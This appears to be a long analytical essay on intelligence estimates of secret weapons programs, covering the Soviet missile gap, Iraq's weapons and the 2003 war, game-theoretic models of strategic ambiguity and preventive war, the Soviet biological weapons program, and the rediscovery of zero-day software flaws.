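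Each service favoured the forecast that suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles for the Air Force, and a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. Other analysts discounted the Army and Navy figures for this reason, although they were the most accurate. According to Kaplan, these analysts also distrusted the Navy because Keith Brewer of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

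### Photographs from orbit

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the flights over their territory. The pilot had been on his way to photograph two suspected missile sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which later proved to be real. In August a secret satellite program called Corona returned its first usable film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but the satellites could keep passing over Soviet territory.

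In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the missile gap was a hoax but warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. Few analysts would have cut their forecasts on his word alone, but that summer Corona photographed two ICBM complexes under construction. The complexes looked like the launch sites at the test range, so analysts now knew what to search for and could rule out many suspected sites.

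The result was the September 1961 estimate, published in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Analysts now thought the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers and would not have many more for some months. They had good coverage of only slightly more than half of the areas most likely to hold ICBMs. That was enough to reject a figure like 200 launchers, because searching half of those areas should then have found about 100. The Air Force still dissented, putting the force at about 50.

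The Soviets had four launchers, so even the corrected estimate was too high. Their first ICBM was enormous and could not stay fueled for long, so around 1958 they apparently decided to build very few and wait for a better design. American analysts were roughly right about how many missiles the Soviets could build, but they kept seeing tests of the first missile and wrongly assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

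Meanwhile the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and Bird and Bird think that the gap favored the Americans by 1961 and probably by 1959. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* by Reeves recounts that Kennedy, on his 17th day in office, was furious to read in the New York Times that his own defense officials had found no evidence of one. His administration still accelerated the Polaris missile submarines and the Minuteman missile, and the Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000. As with the German bomb, programs encouraged by fear of a rival continued after officials learned that the rival was behind.

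The correction weakened Khrushchev's position over Berlin, where he had been using his supposed missiles as a threat. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed. He had some reason to fear that exposure. In July 1961 military and intelligence chiefs had briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, according to a document published by The American Prospect (1994), and some apparently thought an attack might succeed in late 1963.

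### Iraq's hidden program and its missing one

In Iraq, American analysts first missed a real nuclear program. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium for a bomb. Before the Gulf War of 1991, most American analysts thought an Iraqi bomb was at least five years away. The initial American target list contained two nuclear sites. United Nations inspectors, whom Iraq had to admit after its defeat, found more than twenty, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force.

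The inspectors also found calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used them to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, and analysts had not expected anyone to revive the method. Most later estimates put Iraq one to three years from a bomb when the war began.

Iraq also hid a biological weapons program from the inspectors for four years. It began to admit this in July 1995, and admitted much more in August after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. He was broadly right, but his defection showed how much Iraq had lied, which made a deeper impression. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

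In October 2002, while Congress was considering war, American intelligence agencies produced a national estimate on Iraq. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also believed that it had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade, but the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that the program had restarted. Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American investigators agreed with the Department of Energy's experts.

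The claims about biological weapons depended heavily on an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making them in mobile laboratories. German intelligence passed on nearly 100 reports from him but would not let the Americans question him properly. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the vehicles used at one site, but analysts explained it away. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

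Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had given up its biological program in the mid-1990s. He also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once international sanctions ended, so the analysts had been more accurate about his ambitions than about the weapons he had.

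The Silberman-Robb commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure, reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments". It traced part of the error to 1991. Analysts who had missed the earlier program were determined not to be fooled again and came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. When they found nothing, they attributed it to Iraq's skill at concealment.

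Analysts wrongly concluded that activity at suspected Iraqi chemical sites was increasing, partly because the United States had begun photographing the sites more often and so saw more trucks there. Corona satellites had worked much better against Soviet missiles because an ICBM complex is large and stays in one place. Satellite photographs could not rule out the existence of a small laboratory.

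The commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, although it said the atmosphere before the war had not encouraged doubt. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the case for the CIA, argued that with better methods analysts would still have concluded that Iraq probably had some weapons programs, but with less confidence. His argument is persuasive, given what Iraq had hidden before 1995, but lower confidence might have mattered a good deal to a government deciding whether to go to war.

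### Why Iraq left the doubt standing

Saddam could have escaped sanctions, and perhaps invasion, by proving that his weapons were gone. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a study, based on interviews and captured Iraqi records, of why he didn't. According to the study, when Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. He was especially afraid of Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his refusal of inspectors.

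Iraq would also have struggled to prove that its weapons were gone, because it had destroyed many of them in secret in 1991 and kept poor records. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), doubts that Saddam followed a deliberate policy of ambiguity. She argues that Iraqi leaders struggled to decide how much to reveal, since admitting old lies could bring more punishment, and that they could not always get their own officials to cooperate.

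By late 2002 Iraq was trying harder to comply, and this made it look guilty too. Its officers received orders to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, apparently so that old references would not make inspectors suspicious. American intelligence intercepted one such message, and Secretary of State Colin Powell played it to the United Nations as evidence of concealment. Saddam also had little reason to expect a reward for honesty. In 1997 the United States had rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons, and in 1998 it made removing him official policy.

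### When hiding weakness deters

Baliga and Sjöström's paper presents a game-theoretic model of a large, armed state and a small state that can refuse weapons inspections. The small state begins without advanced weapons and secretly decides whether to pay for a project to build them, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the large state decides whether to attack.

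The large state may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove does not want to attack, and a hawk attacks whether or not the small state is armed. An opportunist attacks if it knows that the small state is unarmed and holds back if it knows that an ordinary small state is armed. The small state has a slight chance of being what the paper calls "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons, but they cannot tell whether the small state is crazy.

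An unarmed state has reason to refuse inspectors because the opportunist might attack if it knew the state was weak. An armed state could deter the opportunist by showing its weapons, but it may also refuse, because the large state might then mistake it for the crazy type and attack. In one equilibrium, both armed and unarmed states refuse, and the large state learns nothing from a refusal. In another, armed states always show their weapons, so everyone knows that a state that refuses has none.

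The small state has a strong incentive to build weapons when it knows that inspections will reveal the result. When its capability stays hidden, doubt gives it some protection without the expense. In the model, an ordinary state's secret weapons are useful only if someone attacks, so it builds when

P × s × g > k,

where P is the probability of attack, s the chance that the project succeeds, g the amount by which the weapons would reduce its losses in a war, and k the cost. If the two sides are equal, the state is indifferent and may build only some of the time, which keeps the large state guessing.

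Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the large state's gain from attacking an unarmed opponent is equally likely to be any number between −10 and 10, and fighting an armed opponent lowers that gain by 10. The large state loses 4 by leaving an ordinary armed opponent alone and 14 by leaving a crazy one alone, and one opponent in ten is crazy. Half of large states are then doves, a quarter opportunists and a quarter hawks. Suppose also that projects succeed 80 per cent of the time, k is 0.4 times s × g, and an unarmed state loses 1.25 times g if it is attacked.

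| | Capabilities revealed | Capabilities hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small state starts a project | Always | 54% of the time |
| Small state ends up armed | 80% | 47% |
| Large state attacks | 30% | 40% |

In this example, ambiguity greatly reduces the spread of weapons but makes war more likely. Opportunists who would gain less than 2 don't attack, because the small state might be armed. Those who would gain between 2 and 5 do attack, and sometimes fight a state they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. Every type of large state is still better off with ambiguity, because it faces fewer armed opponents.

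The result depends on the cost of weapons. If they are very cheap, the small state builds them anyway and ambiguity only causes mistakes. If they are expensive enough, it does not build them even when inspectors would expose its weakness, and the usual argument for inspections holds.

In a third equilibrium, the large state speaks first. Some opportunists demand inspections to learn whether an attack is safe. Doves send a friendlier message to discourage the small state from arming, and hawks send the same message because they would rather attack an unarmed country. If hawks are too common, the small state stops believing friendly messages and the equilibrium no longer holds.

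Khrushchev's behaviour fits the part of the model in which an opponent's doubt substitutes for weapons. His boasts let him put off deploying a clumsy missile while he waited for a better one. But the large state in the model can only attack or hold back, while the United States could also build more weapons, and did. The model also leaves out the small state's boasts. An unarmed state could make them as easily as an armed one, so a careful opponent should ignore them, but CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim about mass production.

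The model explains Saddam's refusal to remove all doubt about his weapons better than it explains the Iraq war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections without finding an active weapons program. They could have missed something, as inspectors of AI hardware could, so they couldn't provide the certainty the model assumes. But they did provide evidence, and the United States invaded anyway. The Bush administration looks more like the model's hawk, which no disclosure can deter, than its opportunist.

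### Preventive war on a suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that might attack a rival to stop it from becoming stronger. If everyone can see military investment, there is peace in the model, because the rival doesn't start a dangerous program that would provoke an attack. If the rival can hide the program, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before anyone reacts. The first state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

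Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival has a secret weapons program. Its intelligence services would find such a program 60 per cent of the time and would never report one that did not exist. If they find nothing, the probability of a program falls to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. Suppose also that a finished weapon in the rival's hands would do the government 10 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 2. The government will then attack whenever the probability is above 20 per cent, so it attacks even after the search finds nothing. If the services could find 95 per cent of programs, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 5 per cent and the government would not attack.

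When preventive war is easier, states are more reluctant to start weapons programs, but they also need less suspicion to attack one another. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that have no program. They illustrate this with the invasion of Iraq, which the United States attacked on ambiguous evidence of weapons that Iraq was not building.

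The model fits the last months before the war less well. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. A government in the model would have lowered its estimate. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, so either it gave the inspectors' findings very little weight or it had other reasons for war.

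The missile gap also involved a hidden program and a feared shift in power, but no preventive war followed. That is consistent with the model, because war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would have been immensely costly. *Peaceful Uncertainty* offers another possible reason. Earlier models commonly assume that states know how power will shift. In its model, states must estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and the result is less war. American forecasts of Soviet missiles changed several times in four years, and a government that acted on the highest forecast would have gone to war over a missile force that did not exist.

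Debs and Monteiro find that transparency brings peace, while Baliga and Sjöström find that it can expose an unarmed state to attack. The findings differ because the two papers assume different adversaries. Debs and Monteiro's adversary fights to stop its rival from growing stronger, so proof that the rival is not arming removes the reason for war. Baliga and Sjöström's adversary is an opportunist that wants to attack whenever it would lose little by doing so, and the same proof can lead it to attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* includes both types in one model, where one adversary is inclined to attack a weak country and the other a country that is growing strong. Saddam believed that he faced this combination in Iran and the United States. He could not easily reassure the United States that he was unarmed without also informing Iran, because the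 inspectors reported to the United Nations Security Council and their main findings were public.

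## The secret Soviet biological weapons program

For most of two decades, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program far larger than Iraq's while belonging to a treaty that banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. The United States had just given up its own biological weapons, knowing very little about what the Soviets were doing.

### A wartime false alarm

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or the poisons that some organisms make. Britain and the United States began developing them during the Second World War, largely because they feared that Germany would use them first. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and Britain then made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax to drop on Germany if Germany used biological weapons. American officials thought they needed their program to counter possible use by the Axis powers,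 according to *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of government documents (Mauroni, 2014).

Japan had a large biological weapons program and used the weapons in China. But Hitler had forbidden work on offensive biological weapons, and after the war Allied investigators found little in Germany beyond small-scale research. The American program continued anyway, as the atomic bomb project had, with the Soviet Union as its new justification.

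### Nixon gives up the weapons

By 1969 the American program was small and unpopular. Thousands of sheep had died the year before near an army test site at Dugway, Utah, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn protests. These scandals involved chemicals, but the public barely distinguished between chemical and biological weapons. In April Melvin Laird, President Richard Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review of both.

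In an intelligence estimate that February, analysts said recent evidence pointed to Soviet development of biological weapons. Soviet scientists had been turning botulinum toxin into a fine mist, and the analysts could think of no satisfactory explanation except weapons research. They had too little evidence to estimate which agents the Soviets might have, or in what quantities. In October a CIA official told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the agency had no information on Soviet plans for using such weapons. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, prepared to tell the National Security Council much the same thing on 18 November. According to the minutes in Mauroni's collection, Nixon said, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs."

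Kissinger's staff offered the council four options. The United States could keep a full biological arsenal, only agents that made people ill but did not usually kill them, only offensive and defensive research, or only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred the last option.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the arsenal because nobody could verify what the enemy had. Agents and delivery systems cost only about $7 million a year, and the program's factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days. If the government closed the factory, reopening it would take two or three years. Wheeler thought it would be a catastrophe if the Soviets used biological weapons and the United States could not respond.

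His opponents doubted that germs would be much use for retaliation. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear and a counterattack two weeks more, and that nobody knew how an epidemic would spread. Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent value. Wheeler himself said that a biological attack would call for a massive conventional or nuclear response, and conceded that the chiefs cared less about biological weapons than chemical weapons.

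Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would renounce biological warfare, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He kept the chemical weapons, which most of his advisers did think would deter the Soviets, so moral revulsion alone can't explain the decision.

The renunciation did not depend on Soviet restraint. Nixon told the public that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such limits, and he ordered the CIA to keep watching other countries' programs. In the terms of the worked example, his advisers thought that even if a rival had biological weapons, the United States would be no worse off without them than with them. If they were right, even a certain Soviet program would not have justified an American one. Oppenheimer's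 committee had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Truman had rejected it.

### A treaty without inspectors

In August 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped this demand in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

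*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says that the British draft included on-site verification and that the two superpowers removed it. But a November 1969 options paper by Kissinger's staff describes the draft as having no on-site verification, only a procedure for UN agencies to investigate complaints. The 1969 paper is probably right, since the staff were advising the president on whether to support that draft. In either case, the superpowers weakened the proposal, and they also dropped its ban on research.

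The Soviet government refused to admit foreign inspectors under any arms agreement of that period. The Americans could have insisted on inspections, but they were destroying their own weapons anyway and thought the weapons had little military use, so they seemed to lose nothing by accepting a weak treaty. Some officials worried about the precedent, however. Kissinger's paper warned that supporting the convention might weaken American opposition to unverifiable terms in other agreements.

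Inspectors would also have struggled to tell offensive work from defensive work. In a discussion with Kissinger in October 1969, Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, said that researchers need offensive weapons to test defenses against them. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, suggested drawing the line at engineering development, the stage that makes quick production possible. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive agents where defense required it, and the convention likewise permits its members to keep germs for protective and peaceful purposes. An inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would therefore have had to judge what it was for. Inspectors would have faced the same problem at vaccine factories, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

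### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet program began in 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the convention. The expansion's main supporters were scientists in the Academy of Sciences, officers of the General Staff and officials of the military-industrial commission. They wanted to use the new techniques of molecular genetics to make germs that could survive antibiotics, defeat vaccines and escape detection.

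Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that could use its legitimate medical and industrial work as cover. The ministries of defense, health and agriculture ran other parts of the program. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a testing ground on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard history, puts the total staff at 65,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such program any nation has undertaken.

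The Soviets built at least seven or eight factories that could stand ready until a major war seemed likely and then, within a year of an order, start producing thousands of tons of agents. They did this because a large stockpile would have been easier to discover and some germs do not keep well. By one estimate, the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Anyone looking for stored weapons would have badly underestimated this capability.

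Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union held hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg is more cautious. He says that by 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and systems for delivering them, but their stocks still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. Their bombers could not have reached the continental United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

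The program's laboratory work was more advanced than its arsenal. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet scientists made anthrax and tularemia bacteria that resisted several drugs, and changed the plague bacterium so that standard tests could detect an infection only in its late stages.

### Whether the Soviets thought America was cheating

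Alibek said that the Soviet Union assumed the American program had gone underground after 1969, and American intelligence had given the Soviets a reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

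According to the Bangor Daily News, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest in their 2012 history that this deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both statements can be true, because a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax if it thought its enemy was doing the same.

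There is little evidence for or against the idea that the American deception influenced the Soviet decision to expand the program. Leitenberg found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and could easily omit the reasons for a decision made in 1971. The deception may have had some influence, since the Central Committee approved the expansion about half a year after the false messages ended. But Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American program could be operating. The Soviet program's managers had a reason not to examine that failure too closely, since an American threat justified their budgets.

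Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites in December 1991. He expected to find a hidden biological weapons program and came home convinced that there wasn't one. Some of the people running the Soviet program had therefore wrongly believed for about 20 years that the United States had one too.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed at least 68 people. The authorities told the public that the victims had eaten tainted meat, which was plausible because anthrax was common in the region's livestock.

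The first report in the West came in October, from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, with almost no details. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) follows the American response through declassified documents. In October the CIA treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation for the rumours. Early in 1980, after more reports, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. This evidence had been in American files for most of a year, but nobody had known to look for it.

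The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, filed with the White House in March 1980, reports that every agency except the department itself thought it highly probable that the Soviets still had an active biological weapons program at Sverdlovsk. The department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks, but it saw too little evidence of current production.

The 1969 estimate had already found signs of Soviet weapons development, so Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* slightly overstates the failure when it says that Western analysts had completely missed any clue of Soviet production before the accident. But those signs were suspicious experiments with toxins, which fell far short of evidence that a factory was making anthrax in a large city.

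The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was not persuaded. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long if everyone had breathed in spores on the same day. The analysts had attributed the later deaths to meat from cattle infected by the cloud. Meselson replied that there was no sign of intestinal anthrax, the form people get from eating such meat, and he suspected that the second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors were unreliable. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk also reported seeing nothing unusual.

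Other accusations from the same agencies made scientists more sceptical. In 1982 the CIA concluded that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were using a toxin known as "yellow rain", but later investigations, some of them involving Meselson, failed to support the claim. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat story in the United States, with autopsy data. He called it "completely plausible" and told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported it. CIA analysts remained unconvinced by the Soviet account, which explained the large number of male victims by saying that the head of a household always got the biggest portion of meat.

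The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, and in 1992 he admitted that the military had caused it. That June, Meselson took a team to the city, where they saw the damage that inhaled anthrax causes in preserved tissue from the victims' chests. They returned in 1993 to finish tracing where people had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had also died farther along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

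The CIA had been right about the cause. To explain the late deaths, the analysts had proposed a second route of infection, and Meselson had been right to question that explanation. His team used forgotten experiments from the 1950s, which showed that inhaled spores can take weeks to make someone ill, so inhalation alone could account for the late deaths.

The size of the leak remained in dispute because of what it implied about the site. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount consistent with the defensive research that the convention allows. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 1986 that as much as 10 kilograms had escaped, at least 10,000 times more. William Patrick, who had spent 30 years in American biological weapons research, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Alibek said that Compound 19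 had been making anthrax on an industrial scale and that the leak happened because maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. His account is more useful for judging the site than either estimate of the leak, because even an industrial plant could have released only a small amount of spores.

### Defectors and failed inspections

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could tell British and American officials what Biopreparat's institutes were for and how they were connected. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the accusations made during the Reagan years, which many scientists had thought exaggerated, understated the problem.

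Almost 18 years had passed since the Central Committee approved the expansion. Even if the West discovered the program in early 1980, when analysts pieced together the Sverdlovsk accident, detection took about eight years. Unlike the Soviet atomic test of 1949, a biological weapons laboratory releases no detectable traces unless something goes wrong.

Britain and the United States protested privately about the program in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President George Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher or other senior officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, though Politburo records show that he knew about it. His officials had been discussing since 1986 whether to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. Military officers habitually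 lied to him, and by 1991 he was losing control of the country and depended on hard-liners who would have opposed closing the program.

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Pasechnik had told them what to look for. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the program was real. Alibek, who had helped organise the concealment, defected the following year.

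Yeltsin promised to end the program and in April 1992 decreed that Russia would obey the convention. But he left the same military officials in charge, and after further defections Britain and the United States concluded that the work was still going on. In September the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement, agreeing to visits to the Russian defense ministry's biological sites. The visits began with civilian sites. Russia insisted on seeing Western sites in return, including Pfizer plants, and the governments never agreed on rules for visiting the military laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for dragging out the talks, which stopped in 1996, and Yeltsin for losing interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. In 1998 a senior Russian general still denied the Sverdlovsk leak and said his computer analysis pointed to sabotage meant to discredit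 the institute.

Outsiders gained more access through funding than through diplomacy. American and European programs paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the foreigners who ran the programs could then see what was happening at the sites. No such program reached the defense ministry's three main laboratories, which were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Negotiators also tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheaters and would put American defense and commercial secrets at risk.

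For years the American government said only that it could not be sure Russia had stopped. Its recent compliance reports have gone further, and the April 2025 report states that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the American government denies. Outsiders have little means of checking the American claim because the Russian military sites are closed to them.

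### Whether renunciation was a mistake

On one reading of this history, the Soviets exploited American restraint. They signed a treaty they had already decided to break, and the lack of inspections let them build the largest biological weapons program in history behind a civilian front. Wheeler had warned, correctly, that nobody could verify what the enemy had. His warning about Pine Bluff looks even better in hindsight. A country that can restart production in two or three years is fairly safe if it notices its rival's program promptly, but the United States would not have known it needed to restart.

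The other reading is that giving up the weapons was right whatever the Soviets did, because the weapons added little to American security. If the Soviets had attacked NATO with plague, the United States could have answered with thousands of nuclear weapons, and an American stock of anthrax would hardly have changed the outcome. The anthrax would not have protected soldiers from infection either. Vaccines, drugs and masks might have, and the renunciation left the United States free to develop them.

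Keeping the American program probably would not have restrained the Soviet one either. The Soviets started theirs in 1928 and continued it while the United States had both biological and nuclear weapons. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of their research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American program before 1969. They learned about spreading germs through the air from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime effort, and apparently copied bomb designs from careless Pentagon publications. A continuing American program would have given them more to copy and confirmed their suspicions.

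The second reading is more convincing as a judgment on Nixon's 1969 decision, but the first is a fair criticism of how Western governments treated the convention afterwards. Scientists and officials who took the signed treaty as evidence that the Soviets had stopped gave it far too much weight, and better intelligence would have shown earlier which engineered germs Western vaccines and antibiotics had to defeat. The United States was harmed by its ignorance mainly through weaker defenses. It could tolerate being wrong about Soviet biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and a country without them would have had more reason to listen to Wheeler.

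## Secret software flaws and code-breaking methods that a rival may also hold

Software contains thousands of flaws, and its makers record who reported them, so researchers can count how often two people find the same one. Nobody could do that for the few secret weapons programs. Intelligence agencies regularly decide what to do with a flaw that a rival may also have found, and the counts help with that decision.

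### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to repair. An agency that finds one can use it to break into foreign computers, or it can tell the maker, who will issue a repair called a patch. The patch also protects the agency's targets, but until it is issued, computers in the agency's own country are open to attack through the same flaw.

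In Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation argues that the choice between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret depends on whether the adversary knows about it. If the adversary knows, reporting the flaw takes away one of its weapons. If it doesn't, reporting lets it repair its own computers while keeping whatever secret flaws it has.

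The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, uses the phrase "nobody but us" for a weakness that it thinks no adversary can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former director, explained in 2013 that a weakness might qualify if exploiting it took four acres of supercomputers. This is a judgment about a rival's capability, and it can become wrong without the agency noticing. The rival may buy the computers, or a mathematician may find a method that doesn't need them.

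Since 2017 the American government has made these decisions under a public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. It covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity. An agency that finds such a flaw submits it to a secretariat, a role the NSA fills, according to Inside Privacy. A review board then weighs defense against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and considers the effects on business and relations with other countries. The board includes the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the CIA and the Defense Department.

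One of the review's questions about defense is how likely hostile groups are to discover the flaw or learn of it. The board also considers how widely people use the product and how much harm an attack could do. It can choose something between secrecy and full disclosure, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. But flaws that the government obtained under a confidentiality agreement can be left out of the usual process.

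Rivals can also steal a secret. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA hacking tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world using a flaw that one of the tools exploited. Threatpost reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, answered that Microsoft had issued a patch a couple of months before the worm appeared. Many users had not installed it.

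### Two counts of rediscovery

In March 2017, Ablon and her colleague Andy Bogart published a study of 207 zero-days that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered 0.87 per cent of a given stock of flaws after 90 days and about 5.7 per cent after one year. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before somebody discovered it and made it public.

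In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the public and internal records of four software projects to count how many serious flaws two or more separate finders had reported.

| Software | Years | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
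| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

People often quote a higher figure from this research, 15 to 20 per cent, which appeared in the first version and in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted a mistake. Google's automatic testing system had filed many of the duplicate reports on Chrome, and some others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The researchers checked the records by hand and published the lower figures that October.

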